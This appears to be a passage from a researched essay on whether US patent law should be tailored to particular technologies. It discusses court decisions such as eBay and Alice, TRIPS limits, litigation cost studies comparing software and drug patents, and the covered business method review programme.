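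In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court gave judges more room to decide whether an invention is obvious. The Federal Circuit had been looking mainly for earlier documents that suggested combining the existing parts. The Supreme Court told judges to consider what a skilled person could have worked out, including through ordinary creativity. Burk and Lemley expected more patents to fail in industries with sophisticated engineers and more to survive where people in the field know less.

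### The court that tailored by accident

Burk and Lemley's own evidence creates a problem for their proposal. The Federal Circuit had been tailoring patent law to different technologies for years, mostly without acknowledging it, and Burk and Lemley thought it had set the rules for biotechnology and software "exactly backwards".

Beta-interferon is a protein that the immune system uses against viruses. Under the court's approach, a researcher who isolated the human gene for it could patent that sequence, but not the corresponding genes in other mammals, because she had not written out their sequences. Other people could patent the rat and bat versions. A company developing a treatment might then need permission from many owners, any of whom could hold out for more money. Economists call this an anticommons. Burk and Lemley would make biotechnology patents harder to get but broader, because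 the greatest expense is turning a discovery into an approved product.

In software, they thought the court's rules would produce a few broad patents, some of which would cover a function no matter how a rival programmed it. They recommended making patents on small improvements easier to get but much narrower, so that nobody could control several generations of products. The table lists their recommendations for four industries.

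| Industry | Cost of developing a product | Cost of imitating it | Patents per product | Recommended patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Very high | Low | Traditionally few | Few and broad |
| Biotechnology | High, mostly after the discovery | Low | Several | Few and broad |
| Software | Often low | Somewhat lower | Several | Many and narrow |
| Chips | Very high | Also high | Hundreds or more | Many and narrow |

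The charge that the court got its rules backwards relies on both economic theory and court decisions. Burk and Lemley cite a study which found that drug researchers could often get around the problem of scattered patents, so the harm in biotechnology may have been smaller than the theory predicts. Their account of how the court went wrong is stronger. The court treated DNA as just another chemical compound and applied rules from older chemistry cases without asking whether they suited the newer industry.

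They argue that judges will make better policy deliberately than by accident. In 2003 this was more a hope than a finding. They acknowledged that most of the court's judges had neither a technical background nor patent law experience when appointed, and that the court cited less scholarship than other appeals courts.

### Injunctions after eBay

The Supreme Court soon provided a better example of deliberate tailoring. From the mid-1980s until 2006, when a patent owner won an infringement case, American courts almost always granted an injunction, which is a court order to stop doing something, such as selling the infringing product. The statute says only that courts "may" grant one.

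Automatic injunctions affect drugs and phones differently. If a patent covers a whole drug, an injunction stops sales of only the invention. But suppose a phone earns its maker $100 in profit, and a patented feature accounts for $1 of that. In what lawyers call hold-up, the patent's owner can threaten to stop sales of the entire phone, and the maker might pay $10 or $20 a phone to keep selling it while it redesigns the product.

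Technology companies wanted Congress to change the rule, and drug companies wanted to keep it. A 2005 bill would have told courts to consider the fairness of an injunction in light of all the facts. The Congressional Research Service describes this as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Before Congress settled the argument, the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange*. MercExchange owned a patent on a method of selling goods online and offered to license the patent to other companies. It had won its case against eBay and wanted an injunction.

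The justices held unanimously that winning was not enough. A patent owner must also show four things:

- It has suffered an injury that cannot be undone.
- Money would not be adequate compensation.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Within about two years, trial courts had applied this test dozens of times. Burk and Lemley found that patent owners who competed with the infringer essentially always got an injunction, because nobody could reliably calculate what the lost market share was worth. Owners who only licensed their patents almost never did, since they were asking for money anyway. The one exception was a Texas case involving a nonprofit. The trial courts drew a sharper line than the Supreme Court had asked for, since it had warned against a blanket rule and mentioned universities as licensors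 who might deserve an injunction.

Most drug patents belong to companies that sell drugs, while many of those who sue technology companies over patents sell no products. The same test for permanent injunctions therefore left drug patents about as strong as before but weakened many technology patents. The Congressional Research Service confirms that most refusals of permanent injunctions involved information technology. The test depends on what the patent owner does and what the patent covers, so judges did not have to define "software".

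This is the best evidence for Burk and Lemley's approach. The Supreme Court resolved a dispute that had stalled Congress, and legislators left injunctions out of the reform they passed in 2011. But the automatic rule had also come from a court, the Federal Circuit, and the mistake lasted about twenty years before the Supreme Court corrected it.

### Scholars who wanted more tailoring, or less

Other scholars had already argued for special statutes. Burk and Lemley cite Peter Menell, who called in 1987 for a separate form of protection for software, and Pamela Samuelson and her colleagues, who proposed one in 1994. Nancy Gallini and Suzanne Scotchmer argued that each type of intellectual property right should cover inventions with fairly similar needs. Statutes have two advantages over policy levers. Legislators can change things that judges can't, such as the length of a patent. Companies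 can also read a statute before they invest, whereas they may not learn how a judge will use a lever until they have paid for a lawsuit.

Polk Wagner defended the Federal Circuit's preference for firm rules because they make the law more certain. Burk and Lemley reply that the certainty isn't worth the harm that badly fitted rules do to innovation. In effect they think that harm is greater than the harm from unpredictable judges, but they don't estimate either.

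In *District Courts as Patent Laboratories*, Fromer (2011) agrees that courts should tailor patent law and that the Federal Circuit is central, but argues that Burk and Lemley neglect the trial courts. These are the only courts involved in the great majority of patent cases, and they establish the facts about a technology and its industry on which any tailoring depends. Fromer considers them badly equipped for this because judges and juries often don't understand the technology, most judges know little patent law, and the Federal Circuit often fails to defer to the facts they find. She would send cases to districts where the relevant industry is concentrated, so that judges there could gain experience. That might well improve the fact-finding, but someone would have to decide which industry each case belonged to, and boundary disputes would recur as arguments about where to hold the trial.

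By Burk and Lemley's standards, the courts' later record is mixed. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that putting an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. The rule applies to every field, but judges have seldom used it to cancel patents outside information technology. The decision broadly fits Burk and Lemley's wish to stop software patents from covering whole ideas. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the court went against their advice on biotechnology. Amgen had described 26 antibodies by their sequences and claimed every antibody that worked on the same target in the same way. The justices unanimously rejected the broad claims because Amgen had not taught readers how to make all of those antibodies. They applied a long-standing disclosure rule rather than choosing the best policy for the industry, and Burk and Lemley had blamed that approach for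 the law's earlier mistakes.

### What the world trade rules allow

An international treaty also limits how far Congress can tailor patents to particular technologies. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Article 27.1 requires them to make patents available and enforceable "without discrimination" as to the field of technology. Another article sets a minimum term of twenty years from the filing date, which rules out the shorter software patents that some commentators have proposed. Burk and Lemley observed that neither the United States nor the EU had faithfully followed the rule against discrimination.

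A WTO panel considered the rule in 2000, after the EU complained about two exceptions in Canadian patent law. One let generic manufacturers use a patented invention before the patent expired in order to apply for marketing approval. The other let them build up stocks during the patent's last six months. The panel rejected the stockpiling exception because it took away too much of the patent owner's rights. It allowed the exception for marketing approval and did not accept that this exception discriminated against drugs. The wording covered any product that needed such approval, and the EU had not proved that Canada limited the exception to drugs in practice or intended to put drug companies at a disadvantage.

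The panel distinguished discrimination from a genuine exception for a problem that exists only in certain product areas. A country would therefore struggle to defend a law that weakened software patents just because they covered software. It could more safely limit injunctions whenever a patent covers a small part of a larger product, even though phone makers would benefit far more than drug makers. The panel did not fully define discrimination, so borderline cases remain uncertain, possibly including Burk and Lemley's proposal to allow reverse engineering of patented software but not of other inventions. Leaving the rule to judges would not necessarily avoid a discrimination claim, since a country answers to the WTO for its courts as well as its legislature.

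Governments can also tailor protection outside patent law. The Congressional Research Service points to regulatory exclusivity, which TRIPS controls less tightly. For example, a drug regulator might refuse for several years to approve a generic that relies on the original company's trials.

TRIPS has a separate exception for security. A country may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and may take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in matters such as nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or other emergencies in international relations. This leaves room for secrecy orders, which the American government uses to hold back patents on inventions whose publication could harm national security.

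A government cannot protect a favoured industry merely by citing security. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled on Qatar's complaint that Saudi Arabia had failed to protect a Qatari broadcaster's intellectual property. The panel agreed that relations between the two countries were in an emergency, but it still examined whether each Saudi measure was plausibly connected to security. It accepted Saudi Arabia's reasons for preventing the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not its reasons for failing to prosecute a pirate channel.

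## How do litigation costs differ between technologies under one patent law?

Lawsuits over drug patents and software patents differ in how often they happen and who wins, even though the same statute governs both. Patent litigation also leaves some industries much better off than others. Researchers have measured these differences, mostly with American data, but it is harder to establish whether the single statute causes them.

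### What a lawsuit costs the company being sued

Legal fees are the easiest cost to see. *The Private Costs of Patent Litigation* (Bessen and Meurer, 2006) draws on cases in which a court made the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. Companies that defended themselves through to a verdict had spent an average of $2.46 million, in 1992 dollars. But fewer than one patent lawsuit in twenty reached trial, and average fees for all suits were about half a million dollars.

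Bessen and Meurer, researchers at Boston University's law school, thought that other losses mattered more. A lawsuit takes up managers' and engineers' time, and customers may avoid a product that a court could take off the market. Intel once sued Cyrix, a start-up that made compatible microprocessors. Most computer makers also bought from Intel and were reluctant to buy from Cyrix during the case. Cyrix won after a year and a half, but by then Intel had sped up work on competing chips and Cyrix had lost much of its advantage.

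Companies don't publish losses of this kind, so Bessen and Meurer inferred them from share prices. They used 2,648 lawsuits against American public companies from 1984 to 1999. For each company, they measured how its shares had moved with the market over the previous 200 trading days, and then looked for an unusual change around the date of the lawsuit. The method, called an event study, fits this equation:

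share return = *a* + *b* × market return + *c* × *D* + random error

*D* equals 1 from the day before the lawsuit is filed to 24 trading days after filing, and 0 otherwise. *c* therefore measures how much the shares gained or lost beyond what the market's movement would predict.

On average, the companies lost about 0.5% of their market value. Small companies lost a larger share, and companies sued alongside others lost almost nothing. Bessen and Meurer used a loss of 0.564% for a company that had at least 500 employees and was the only defendant. That is $5.6 million for a company worth $1 billion. They then calculated how much the company would have to invest to regain that value. In this example it would be roughly $3 million, because a dollar of investment typically added more than a dollar to market value.

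Across all the lawsuits, the mean cost was $28.7 million and the median was $2.9 million, in 1992 dollars. The gap mostly reflects differences in company size, because Bessen and Meurer applied the same few percentages to every company. The 95% confidence interval for the average loss runs from about 0.2% to 0.8% of market value, so the true mean cost could be less than half the published figure.

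### Similar costs but very different profits

Relative to research spending, patent lawsuits were about as heavy a burden for drug companies as for technology companies. From 1996 to 1999, the cost of being sued equalled 14.1% of research spending in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, 14.8% in electronics, computers and software, and 5.3% in other manufacturing. The percentage that a company lost per lawsuit did not differ significantly by industry.

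The industries differed far more in what they earned from their own patents. Bessen and Meurer (2008) estimated in *Of Patents and Property* that the average patent held by a large drug company was worth at least ten times as much as the average patent in other industries. Chemical and drug companies earned far more from patents than lawsuits cost them. Companies in other industries may have broken even in the 1980s, but their litigation costs then rose sharply. According to a review of Bessen and Meurer's book published by the Independent Institute, lawsuits outside chemicals and drugs cost the companies accused of infringement about $2 billion a year in the 1980s and $12 billion in 1999, when their patents earned them about $3 billion.

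Bessen and Meurer concluded that the average public company outside chemicals and drugs would have been better off if patents did not exist. Their conclusion concerns company profits, not how many inventions the public would have lost. Their comparison somewhat favors patents because it counts profits from patents worldwide but the cost of lawsuits only in the United States.

### Formulas and abstract claims

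Owners are much more likely to sue over some kinds of patent than others. In *Patent Failure in the Digital World*, Bessen estimates that 1.1% of chemical patents end up in a lawsuit, compared with 4.6% of software patents and 13.7% of patents on business methods, such as a way of running an online auction. Yet software and business-method patents tend to be worth less than chemical ones, according to *What's wrong with software patents?* (Research on Innovation, 2008), by Bessen and Meurer.

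They attribute this to the unclear boundaries of software patents. A patent ends with numbered sentences, called claims, that define what nobody else may make, use or sell. A claim to a new molecule, by contrast, can show which atoms it contains and how they are joined. A rival's chemist can then test whether a pill contains that molecule. Two companies may still argue about whether the patent is valid, but they seldom disagree about what it covers.

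Bessen contrasts this with a software patent, based on a 1992 application, that its owner, Lodsys, used against developers of phone apps. Its first claim covers "units of a commodity" with a user interface for "two-way local interaction", a memory that stores users' opinions of the commodity, and a means of sending them to a central location. Those words could describe an office copier with a feedback button, or almost any app that asks for a rating. An app developer who read the claim carefully might still not know whether it applied to her.

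Courts can also interpret such words broadly. A company called E-Data owned a patent on a kiosk for shops that referred to a "point of sale location". Many people in the computer industry took this to mean the place in a shop where customers pay, but the Federal Circuit decided that it meant any place where someone completes an online purchase. The patent then covered a large part of internet commerce, and E-Data sued many companies.

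*Limits of Property* (Bessen, 2012), a set of slides, compares how often parties appealed over the meaning of a patent claim, with the average for all patents set at 1. The rate was 0.8 for chemical patents, 2.2 for software patents and 6.7 for business-method patents. The slides don't state whether the rate is per patent or per lawsuit. If it is per patent, software would have a higher rate simply because it attracts more lawsuits.

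### Finding the patents in the first place

A company can respect a patent only if it knows the patent exists. Mulligan and Lee, in *Scaling the Patent System*, point out that a drug company can search by chemical formula. The FDA's Orange Book links approved drugs to their patents, and a company can use a commercial database to find patents and other literature on a given molecule. The search takes about as long whether the database holds a thousand patents or a million.

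Software has no equivalent of a chemical formula to search by. A company that has written a word processor can search for "page layout" or "printing", but the relevant patent may use other words. To be certain, its lawyers would have to read every software patent. Mulligan and Lee imagine an industry of *n* companies that each own one patent. If reading a patent takes an hour, each company needs *n* − 1 hours and the industry needs *n*(*n* − 1). Doubling the number of companies roughly quadruples the total. With 30,000 companies, each would need about 15 full-time patent lawyers, and lawyers across the industry would bill almost 900 million hours.

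No industry does this, and Mulligan and Lee argue that most software companies don't try to avoid infringement. Computers that read patents in bulk could make the search much cheaper, but a company would still have to guess how a court would interpret the claims it found.

The contrast between molecules and software is weaker for the drug patents that reach court. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found that 90% of the Orange Book patents in lawsuits were "secondary", meaning they covered a minor change to an existing drug rather than a new chemical. A rival can still find such a patent by looking up the drug, but what the patent covers may be less clear than it is for a patent on a molecule.

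### Who wins in court

Allison, Lemley and Schwartz (2015), in *Our Divided Patent System*, studied every substantive court decision in patent cases filed in 2008 and 2009. Lemley and Schwartz, both experienced patent litigators, read the court records themselves because they thought the cases too complicated for students. Allison sorted the patents by technology. The cases produced 636 final outcomes, counting each patent in each case separately. An owner won only if the patent survived and the court found that the defendant had infringed it.

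Patent owners won 26% of the time overall, but the rate varied greatly between technologies. The table shows their win rates alongside Bessen's estimates of how often patents reach court. The two sources cover different periods and define the categories somewhat differently.

| Technology | Patents that end up in a lawsuit | Final rulings the owner won | Claims challenged as unclear that a court struck down |
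|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1.1% | 52.1% (62 of 119) | 3.0% (1 of 33) |
| Software | 4.6% | 13.5% (30 of 223) | 24.4% (22 of 90) |
| Business methods (part of software) | 13.7% | 17% | About a third |
| Biotechnology | 3.2% | 5.6% (2 of 36) | None of 3 |

The last column is the most direct evidence for Bessen and Meurer's explanation. Challenges for "indefiniteness", which argue that a patent's claims are too unclear to be valid, succeeded eight times as often against software patents as against chemical ones. Part of the difference comes from a rule requiring patents that use a certain style of software claim to disclose an algorithm. Courts developed the rule during the study period, after the patents had been written.

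However, courts found 155 times that the defendant had not infringed a software patent and 68 times that the patent was invalid, so unclear claims were not the main reason that owners of software patents lost. Allison and colleagues suggest that owners may be asserting their patents against products that the patents don't cover. Vague claims would encourage this, but so would the hope that a defendant will pay to avoid a trial.

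Biotechnology products, like drugs, take years of expensive development, but owners of biotechnology patents won only two of their 36 final rulings. This doesn't fit the usual account that drug makers need strong patents and programmers don't. The sample is small, and seven of the twelve patents that courts invalidated came from a single dispute over human genes, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013.

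### Why these cases may mislead

Most patent disputes end in a private settlement. Allison and colleagues estimate that the final rulings they studied represent about 5% of lawsuits and less than 0.1% of all patents. If software owners settle their strong cases and chemical owners take theirs to a final ruling, the win rates would differ even if the patents were equally good. Allison and colleagues could not tell which way this selection had skewed their results.

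Generic drugs are the clearest case. A generic manufacturer has to copy the original drug's active ingredient to get quick approval, so it often has little basis for denying infringement, and some manufacturers concede it. This weak position reflects how the government approves medicines rather than how well the patents were written, and it helps explain why courts found infringement in 68% of chemical disputes and only 20% of software disputes. Drug companies also often paid generic rivals to drop their challenges. Those payments might have removed either the weakest patents or the weakest challenges from the sample, depending on which side was keener to settle.

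Software is unusual in how many lawsuits come from companies that own patents but sell no products. Bessen calculates that 62% of these companies' lawsuits involve software patents. Defendants can't countersue such a company for infringement, so it has less reason to avoid suing. This business model may therefore explain some of the difference in litigation costs between software and chemicals, although unclear patents probably make the model more profitable.

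A patent owner can often choose among several districts, and in earlier work on the same cases, Allison and colleagues found that outcomes varied between the busiest districts. If owners of one kind of patent favour particular districts, the effects of local practice could look like effects of the technology.

Allison and colleagues tried to control for some of these influences, including the patent's age and the number of defendants. Owners of software patents were still significantly less likely to win than owners of chemical patents. This result makes chance and a few simple explanations less likely, but it cannot show how the settled cases would have ended.

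### Objections to the cost estimates

When a company is sued over a patent and its share price falls, the fall may reflect a transfer to the patent owner rather than a loss to society. If a court makes an infringer pay for an invention it has been using, for example, the money goes to the inventor. Bessen and Meurer tested for this by checking the patent owners' share prices, and found that those prices did not rise. In most of their calculations they fell slightly, though the fall was not always statistically significant. That makes a simple transfer between the two parties unlikely.

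Katznelson (2016), in *The $83 Billion Patent Litigation Fallacy*, replies that the gains could go to others, because investors may expect a company that has been sued once to start paying many patent owners it had ignored. Katznelson is an inventor with 23 patents, so he has an interest in the argument. He is criticizing a later estimate by Bessen, Meurer and a colleague, who used the same method to put the cost of lawsuits by companies without products at $83 billion a year.

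Katznelson also objects that Bessen and Meurer stopped measuring too soon. Investors dislike uncertainty, so a share price may drop when a lawsuit begins and recover when it ends. He followed three cases to their conclusion. In one, the chip maker Micron lost 2.45% of its value when the lawsuit began and gained more than 9% when it settled, because the settlement gave it access to a large collection of patents. Three cases he picked himself cannot show what usually happens, but Bessen and Meurer should have measured how share prices changed when lawsuits ended. Katznelson also cites the law professor Glynn Lunney, who found that share prices can fall after bad news ten times more than any reasonable estimate of lost earnings.

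Allison and colleagues record the same dispute. One of those colleagues, Schwartz, had argued with a co-author that one estimate was "facially implausible". It put the average cost of each lawsuit by a company without products at $122 million or more per defendant. The $28.7 million figure is lower, but it also assumes that investors judge the damage correctly within a few weeks. The conclusion that lawsuits cost much more than legal fees is safer than any particular total. These objections do not affect the figures on how often patent owners sue and win, which come from court records.

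### Lawsuits since 2024

The cost estimates end in 1999, and patent litigation has changed since then. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* counts 4,531 patent cases in US district courts in 2025, up from 4,053 in 2024. More than a quarter were in the Eastern District of Texas. The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4,547, from the legal data company Lex Machina. It lists Apple, Samsung and Google among the most frequent defendants.

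The number of lawsuits then fell to 858 in the first quarter of 2026, down 21.6% from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026). Companies without products filed 469 of them. The article suggests that patent owners are concentrating on fewer cases with more money at stake.

Software does not explain all the recent changes in patent litigation. Lex Machina (2025) attributed much of the rise in 2024 to lawsuits over generic drugs and over design patents, which protect a product's appearance. Courts awarded more than $4.3 billion in damages that year, in only about 90 cases. Comparable figures for legal fees are much older. In a 2001 survey that Bessen and Meurer cite, patent lawyers estimated that a case taken through trial cost about $3 million when more than $25 million was at stake, and the estimates rose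 substantially in the next two surveys.

### How much of the cost comes from having one statute?

None of these studies compares the same technology under a uniform statute and a tailored one, so they don't show what share of the cost comes from uniformity. Research on Innovation reports that software patents accounted for 38% of public companies' litigation costs in 1999. That is roughly the most a special law for software could have saved, even if it had prevented all of those lawsuits.

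A realistic saving would be smaller. Suppose better rules had reduced the share of software patents that reach court from 4.6% to 2.2%, Bessen's figure for miscellaneous technologies. This would have eliminated about half the software lawsuits and, if those lawsuits were of average cost, about a fifth of the total cost. The estimate is rough, but most of the cost would probably remain.

Having one statute may not have caused even that fifth. During the 1980s, under the same statute, owners sued over software patents about as often as over other patents. Courts were stricter then about which software inventions qualified for a patent. In the 1990s, the Federal Circuit adopted light disclosure rules for software, under which a patent need not include code or a flowchart. *What's Wrong with the Patent System?* argues that software is abstract by nature, but that courts made the problem worse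 by applying the rules that limit abstract claims less strictly to software than to other fields. If so, some of the extra lawsuits came from courts failing to apply the law uniformly.

The courts may also have contributed to the wider increase in patent lawsuits. In *The Patent Litigation Explosion*, Bessen and Meurer (2004) found that the number of these lawsuits doubled in the 1990s, and that the rise in companies' risk of being sued could not be explained by extra patents, research spending, company values or a changing mix of industries. They thought legal changes were the most likely cause, but reached that conclusion mainly by ruling out the alternatives.

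Uniform rules probably did raise software's litigation costs somewhat. The 1984–1999 estimates date from before *eBay*, when near-automatic injunctions gave owners of patents on small software features too much bargaining power. The twenty-year term was also long for software. Patent profits show a different kind of cost from uniformity. Being sued cost drug and technology companies similar shares of their research budgets, but only the drug companies earned enough from their patents to outweigh that cost.

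## What happened when patent law set special rules for one industry?

In 2011 Congress created a special procedure for challenging some business-method patents, which end up in court far more often than most others. The procedure, called the covered business method programme, ran from September 2012 to September 2020 and is the best-documented American attempt to tailor patent law to one industry. It removed many weak patents, but companies spent years arguing about which patents it covered.

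### Why Congress singled out business methods

Until 1998, most American lawyers thought that nobody could patent a way of doing business. The Federal Circuit decided otherwise that year in *State Street Bank*, and applications rose quickly. *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that examiners had less training in business methods than in other fields and granted some patents on techniques already in wide use.

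In 1999 and 2000, a company called DataTreasury obtained two such patents on capturing, storing and sending images of financial data. It sued some of the country's largest banks. Many settled, and a judge ordered one bank to pay more than $53 million. The patent office did not rule the two patents invalid until 2015.

The America Invents Act of 2011 gave companies accused of infringing a covered patent a cheaper way to challenge it. They could take it to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the patent office, where three technically trained judges hear each case. The board had up to six months to decide whether to accept a challenge and normally another year to rule on it.

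The same Act created a permanent procedure, called inter partes review, for challenging patents on any technology. A challenger can argue only that the invention was obvious or not new, and can cite only earlier patents and printed publications. Under the business-method programme, a challenger could also argue that the patent was unclear or that it covered something that cannot be patented, such as an abstract idea. A company facing a vague patent therefore had good reason to want it classed as a business method.

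### What counted as "financial"

Congress defined a covered patent as one that claims a way of processing data or doing other work to provide or manage a "financial product or service". It excluded patents for "technological inventions". The patent office copied this definition into its regulations without explaining it further.

The board's judges then applied a wider test, accepting patents on anything financial in nature or "incidental" or "complementary" to a financial activity. The quoted words came from a Senate speech by Charles Schumer. At first the Federal Circuit also read the category broadly. In *Versata v. SAP* (2015), a case about a method of setting prices, it agreed that "financial" was not limited to banks, insurers and similar firms. It later accepted that the category covered patents on selling music downloads and on rewarding phone users who passed on advertisements.

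A case about phone location data set the limit. Unwired Planet owned a patent on a system that lets phone users decide which applications may learn where they are, for example by time of day. Google challenged the patent in October 2013. The challenged claims did not mention money, but the patent's description noted that a hotel, restaurant or shop might want to know that a phone was nearby in order to send it advertising. The board reasoned that advertising could lead to sales, accepted the case, and ruled the claims invalid in April 2015.

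In *Unwired Planet, LLC v. Google Inc* (November 2016), the Federal Circuit threw out the board's ruling. The court explained that a new lightbulb does not become a financial invention because it works well in bank vaults, nor does a ditch-digging machine because its owner can sell the dirt. Almost any patent could lead to a sale, so the board's test put hardly any limit on the definition.

The judges also found that the senators had disagreed. Jon Kyl wanted the programme to cover technology for clearing cheques electronically. Richard Durbin worried that it might also cover machines that count and sort banknotes, and Schumer assured him that Congress did not intend this. Yet such machines would easily have met the test that the board took from Schumer's speech.

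Goodwin (2016), the law firm that represented Unwired Planet, noted that the court had never before reversed the board on whether a patent was eligible for the programme. The change was hard to predict because, as Doyle points out in *What Patents Can Be Challenged in the Patent Office*, each of the three judges had joined an earlier opinion that read the category broadly. The court also left open whether Unwired Planet's patent was valid. The procedure was meant to take eighteen months, but more than three years after Google filed its challenge, the board had to decide again whether it could hear the case.

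Three months later, in *Secure Axcess v. PNC Bank*, the court considered a patent on a way to check that a web page is genuine. The patent's description used a bank's website as an example, and its owner had sued about fifty financial institutions. The majority held that this did not make the patent financial, because whom an owner sues does not determine what the patent covers. Judge Alan Lourie dissented and gave weight to the list of defendants. His view fits the programme's history, since lawsuits against banks were a large part of the reason for it. But under his approach, a patent could enter the category because its owner sued a bank, even if its text stayed the same.

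The board had already become stricter after *Unwired Planet*, though it was not entirely consistent. In December 2016, in a dispute between the travel site Kayak and IBM, it asked whether the uses of an invention *must* be financial, not whether they could be. One of its judges warned against turning this into a rigid rule. A month later the board accepted a challenge to SIPCO's patent on wireless communication with remote devices, partly because one claim mentioned a cash machine. If the patent's lawyer had left out that claim, the programme might not have covered the patent.

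### What counted as "technological"

The exclusion for technological inventions caused a separate argument. Under the patent office's rule, an invention was technological if it had a technological feature that was new and not obvious, and if it solved "a technical problem using a technical solution". This definition is largely circular. The rule also required the board to consider, before accepting a case, whether part of the invention was new and not obvious, which was often the question the parties wanted the review to settle.

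The Federal Circuit found the rule unhelpful but could still decide the easier cases. It ruled that adding ordinary computer parts, such as memory or a network connection, did not make a business method technological, and that software for generating restaurant menus was not a technological invention.

The judges disagreed about harder cases. In a petition reproduced on Fed Circuit Blog, the petitioner asked the Supreme Court whether an invention could be technological without a new and non-obvious technical feature, and said the question had "sharply divided" the Federal Circuit's panels. In November 2020, two months after the programme closed to new challenges, the Federal Circuit decided in the SIPCO case that it had no power to review the board's decisions about eligibility. If it had taken that view earlier, *Unwired Planet* would have been decided differently, and the board's broad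 test might have survived.

### What the programme achieved

Between September 2012 and September 2017, accused companies filed 524 petitions against 359 patents. GAO shows that the same results can make the board look severe or moderate.

| Cases counted | Cases in which the board ruled at least part of the patent invalid |
|---|---|
| Petitions that reached a final written decision | 175 of 181 (96.7%) |
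| All petitions with an outcome | 175 of 492 (35.6%) |
| All patents with an outcome | 120 of 329 (36.5%) |

The first figure is high because the board held a trial only if it already thought at least one claim was more likely than not invalid. Many other disputes settled. The lower figures are a better guide to what happened to the patents that companies challenged. For comparison, about a quarter of inter partes petitions with an outcome invalidated at least part of the patent. The difference could mean that business-method patents were weaker, that challengers had more arguments available, or both.

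The board finished all 181 trials within the legal time limits. A court case could take several years and cost several million dollars. People with experience of the programme told GAO that it generally cost much less, although GAO gives no average. The fee for challenging up to fifteen claims was $30,000, not including lawyers' bills.

GAO interviewed 38 people, including patent owners, challengers, lawyers and academics. They generally agreed that the programme had reduced lawsuits over business methods. Owners risked losing a patent if they sued, so some sued less or accepted smaller settlements. The interviewees were not a random sample, and many had an interest in the answer.

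They also gave some of the credit to *Alice*, the 2014 Supreme Court decision against patents that merely put an abstract idea on an ordinary computer. Challengers could use it in court against many of the same patents, sometimes at less cost than a board trial. *Alice* does not seem to have made the programme redundant immediately, since monthly figures from Neumann (2018), in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, show that petitions peaked at 26 in May 2015, almost a year after the decision. There were none in August or September 2017. By then the Federal Circuit had narrowed the category, and challengers may already have dealt with the weakest patents. A few people told GAO that some owners were waiting for the programme to expire before they sued.

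### Whether the benefits were worth the disputes

Nobody has calculated what the boundary disputes cost, but GAO's figures give some idea of how often they mattered. Challengers also used inter partes review against 92 of the 359 patents, in some cases because they were unsure whether the patent was eligible for the business-method programme. The board held no business-method trial on 50 of those 92, and GAO thinks many of the 50 were ineligible. Some companies therefore paid for two challenges when one would have been enough. Others filed twice for other reasons, such as the page limit on petitions.

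The uncertainty also affected owners whose patents nobody challenged. Several people told GAO that the board's early interpretation had exposed more software and business-method patents to challenge than Congress intended and had lowered their value. The limited data on patent sales also indicate that prices fell. Part of that fall may have been justified, since an invalid patent should be worth little, but owners of valid patents near the boundary lost value too.

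The programme probably did more good than harm, mainly because putting a patent in the wrong category had limited consequences. A patent that wrongly entered the programme went before different judges, but the basic requirements for validity were the same as in court. The owner was still at a disadvantage, because the board read claims more broadly than courts did, which made them easier to invalidate. If the category had determined how long a patent lasted, every mistake would have changed the owner's rights for years.

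The programme may not have needed to be limited to one industry. Most of the people GAO interviewed wanted to keep letting challengers raise a wider range of arguments before expert judges, and many wanted to extend this beyond business methods, though they disagreed on how far. Much of the benefit came from a cheap and competent procedure. Congress could have offered that procedure for every patent and avoided the argument about what "financial" means, although owners of drug patents would probably have opposed this.

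Boundary disputes also made it important for the board to decide cases consistently, but it was slow to set up checks. GAO found that the board had no written procedure for checking whether its decisions were consistent with one another. According to GAO, the patent office responded with four guidance documents, the last issued in March 2019, about eighteen months before the programme ended.

### Chips, drugs and surgery

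Congress has written narrower rules for other fields. It passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 to stop rivals from copying a chip's layout. The Act covers mask works, the patterns that manufacturers use to build up a chip's layers. Burk and Lemley report that Congress debated the law for six years, and that by 2003 there was only one reported court case interpreting it. They think the most likely reason is that manufacturers changed the way they made chips, so that direct copying of mask works stopped being the main threat. Deterrence may also explain part of the lack of cases. The category of mask works was clear and little disputed, but the problem it described soon became less important.

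A special rule for biotechnology processes, passed in 1995, became unnecessary even faster. It relaxed the obviousness test to make certain processes easier to patent, but the Federal Circuit reached much the same result under the ordinary test that same year.

Longer terms for drug patents have lasted better. A drug company usually applies for a patent years before it can sell the drug, because it must first complete trials and obtain the FDA's approval. Since 1984, the Hatch-Waxman Act has let it recover some of that time. For time spent after the patent is granted, the basic calculation is:

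extension = ½ × time in clinical trials + time under FDA review

Six years of trials and eighteen months of review would add four and a half years to the patent's term. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave the patent with more than fourteen years to run after approval.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends on a dated decision by another agency. It also covers medical devices and some other products that need the FDA's approval. An implant that releases a drug might be hard to classify as a drug or a device, but it can qualify for an extension either way.

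The clear boundary did not stop companies from exploiting other parts of the Act. To encourage cheaper generic copies, the Act also gave the first company to challenge a drug's patents a temporary head start over other generic makers. Some drug companies paid that challenger to stay off the market, which could keep other generic makers waiting too. Burk and Lemley cite litigation over the heart drug Cardizem as an example. Special treatment also encouraged requests for more. A 1999 bill would have extended the patent on the allergy drug Claritin, and Congress had already lengthened one small group of patents.

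Doctors received a different kind of exception in 1996, after one eye surgeon sued another over a technique for cataract operations. The owner of a patent on a medical procedure generally cannot obtain damages or an injunction against a doctor who performs it or the doctor's hospital. The patent remains valid, and companies can still enforce patents on drugs and surgical equipment. World trade rules do not prevent this exception, since TRIPS lets countries refuse patents on surgical methods altogether, according to the Congressional Research Service.

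This rule depends on who performs the procedure and what they do, both of which are usually easy to establish. It seems to have caused few disputes, but that is fairly weak evidence that it is well designed. Many patent owners would not want to sue surgeons anyway, so nobody has had much reason to test its limits.

### Why a fuel injector can belong to two industries

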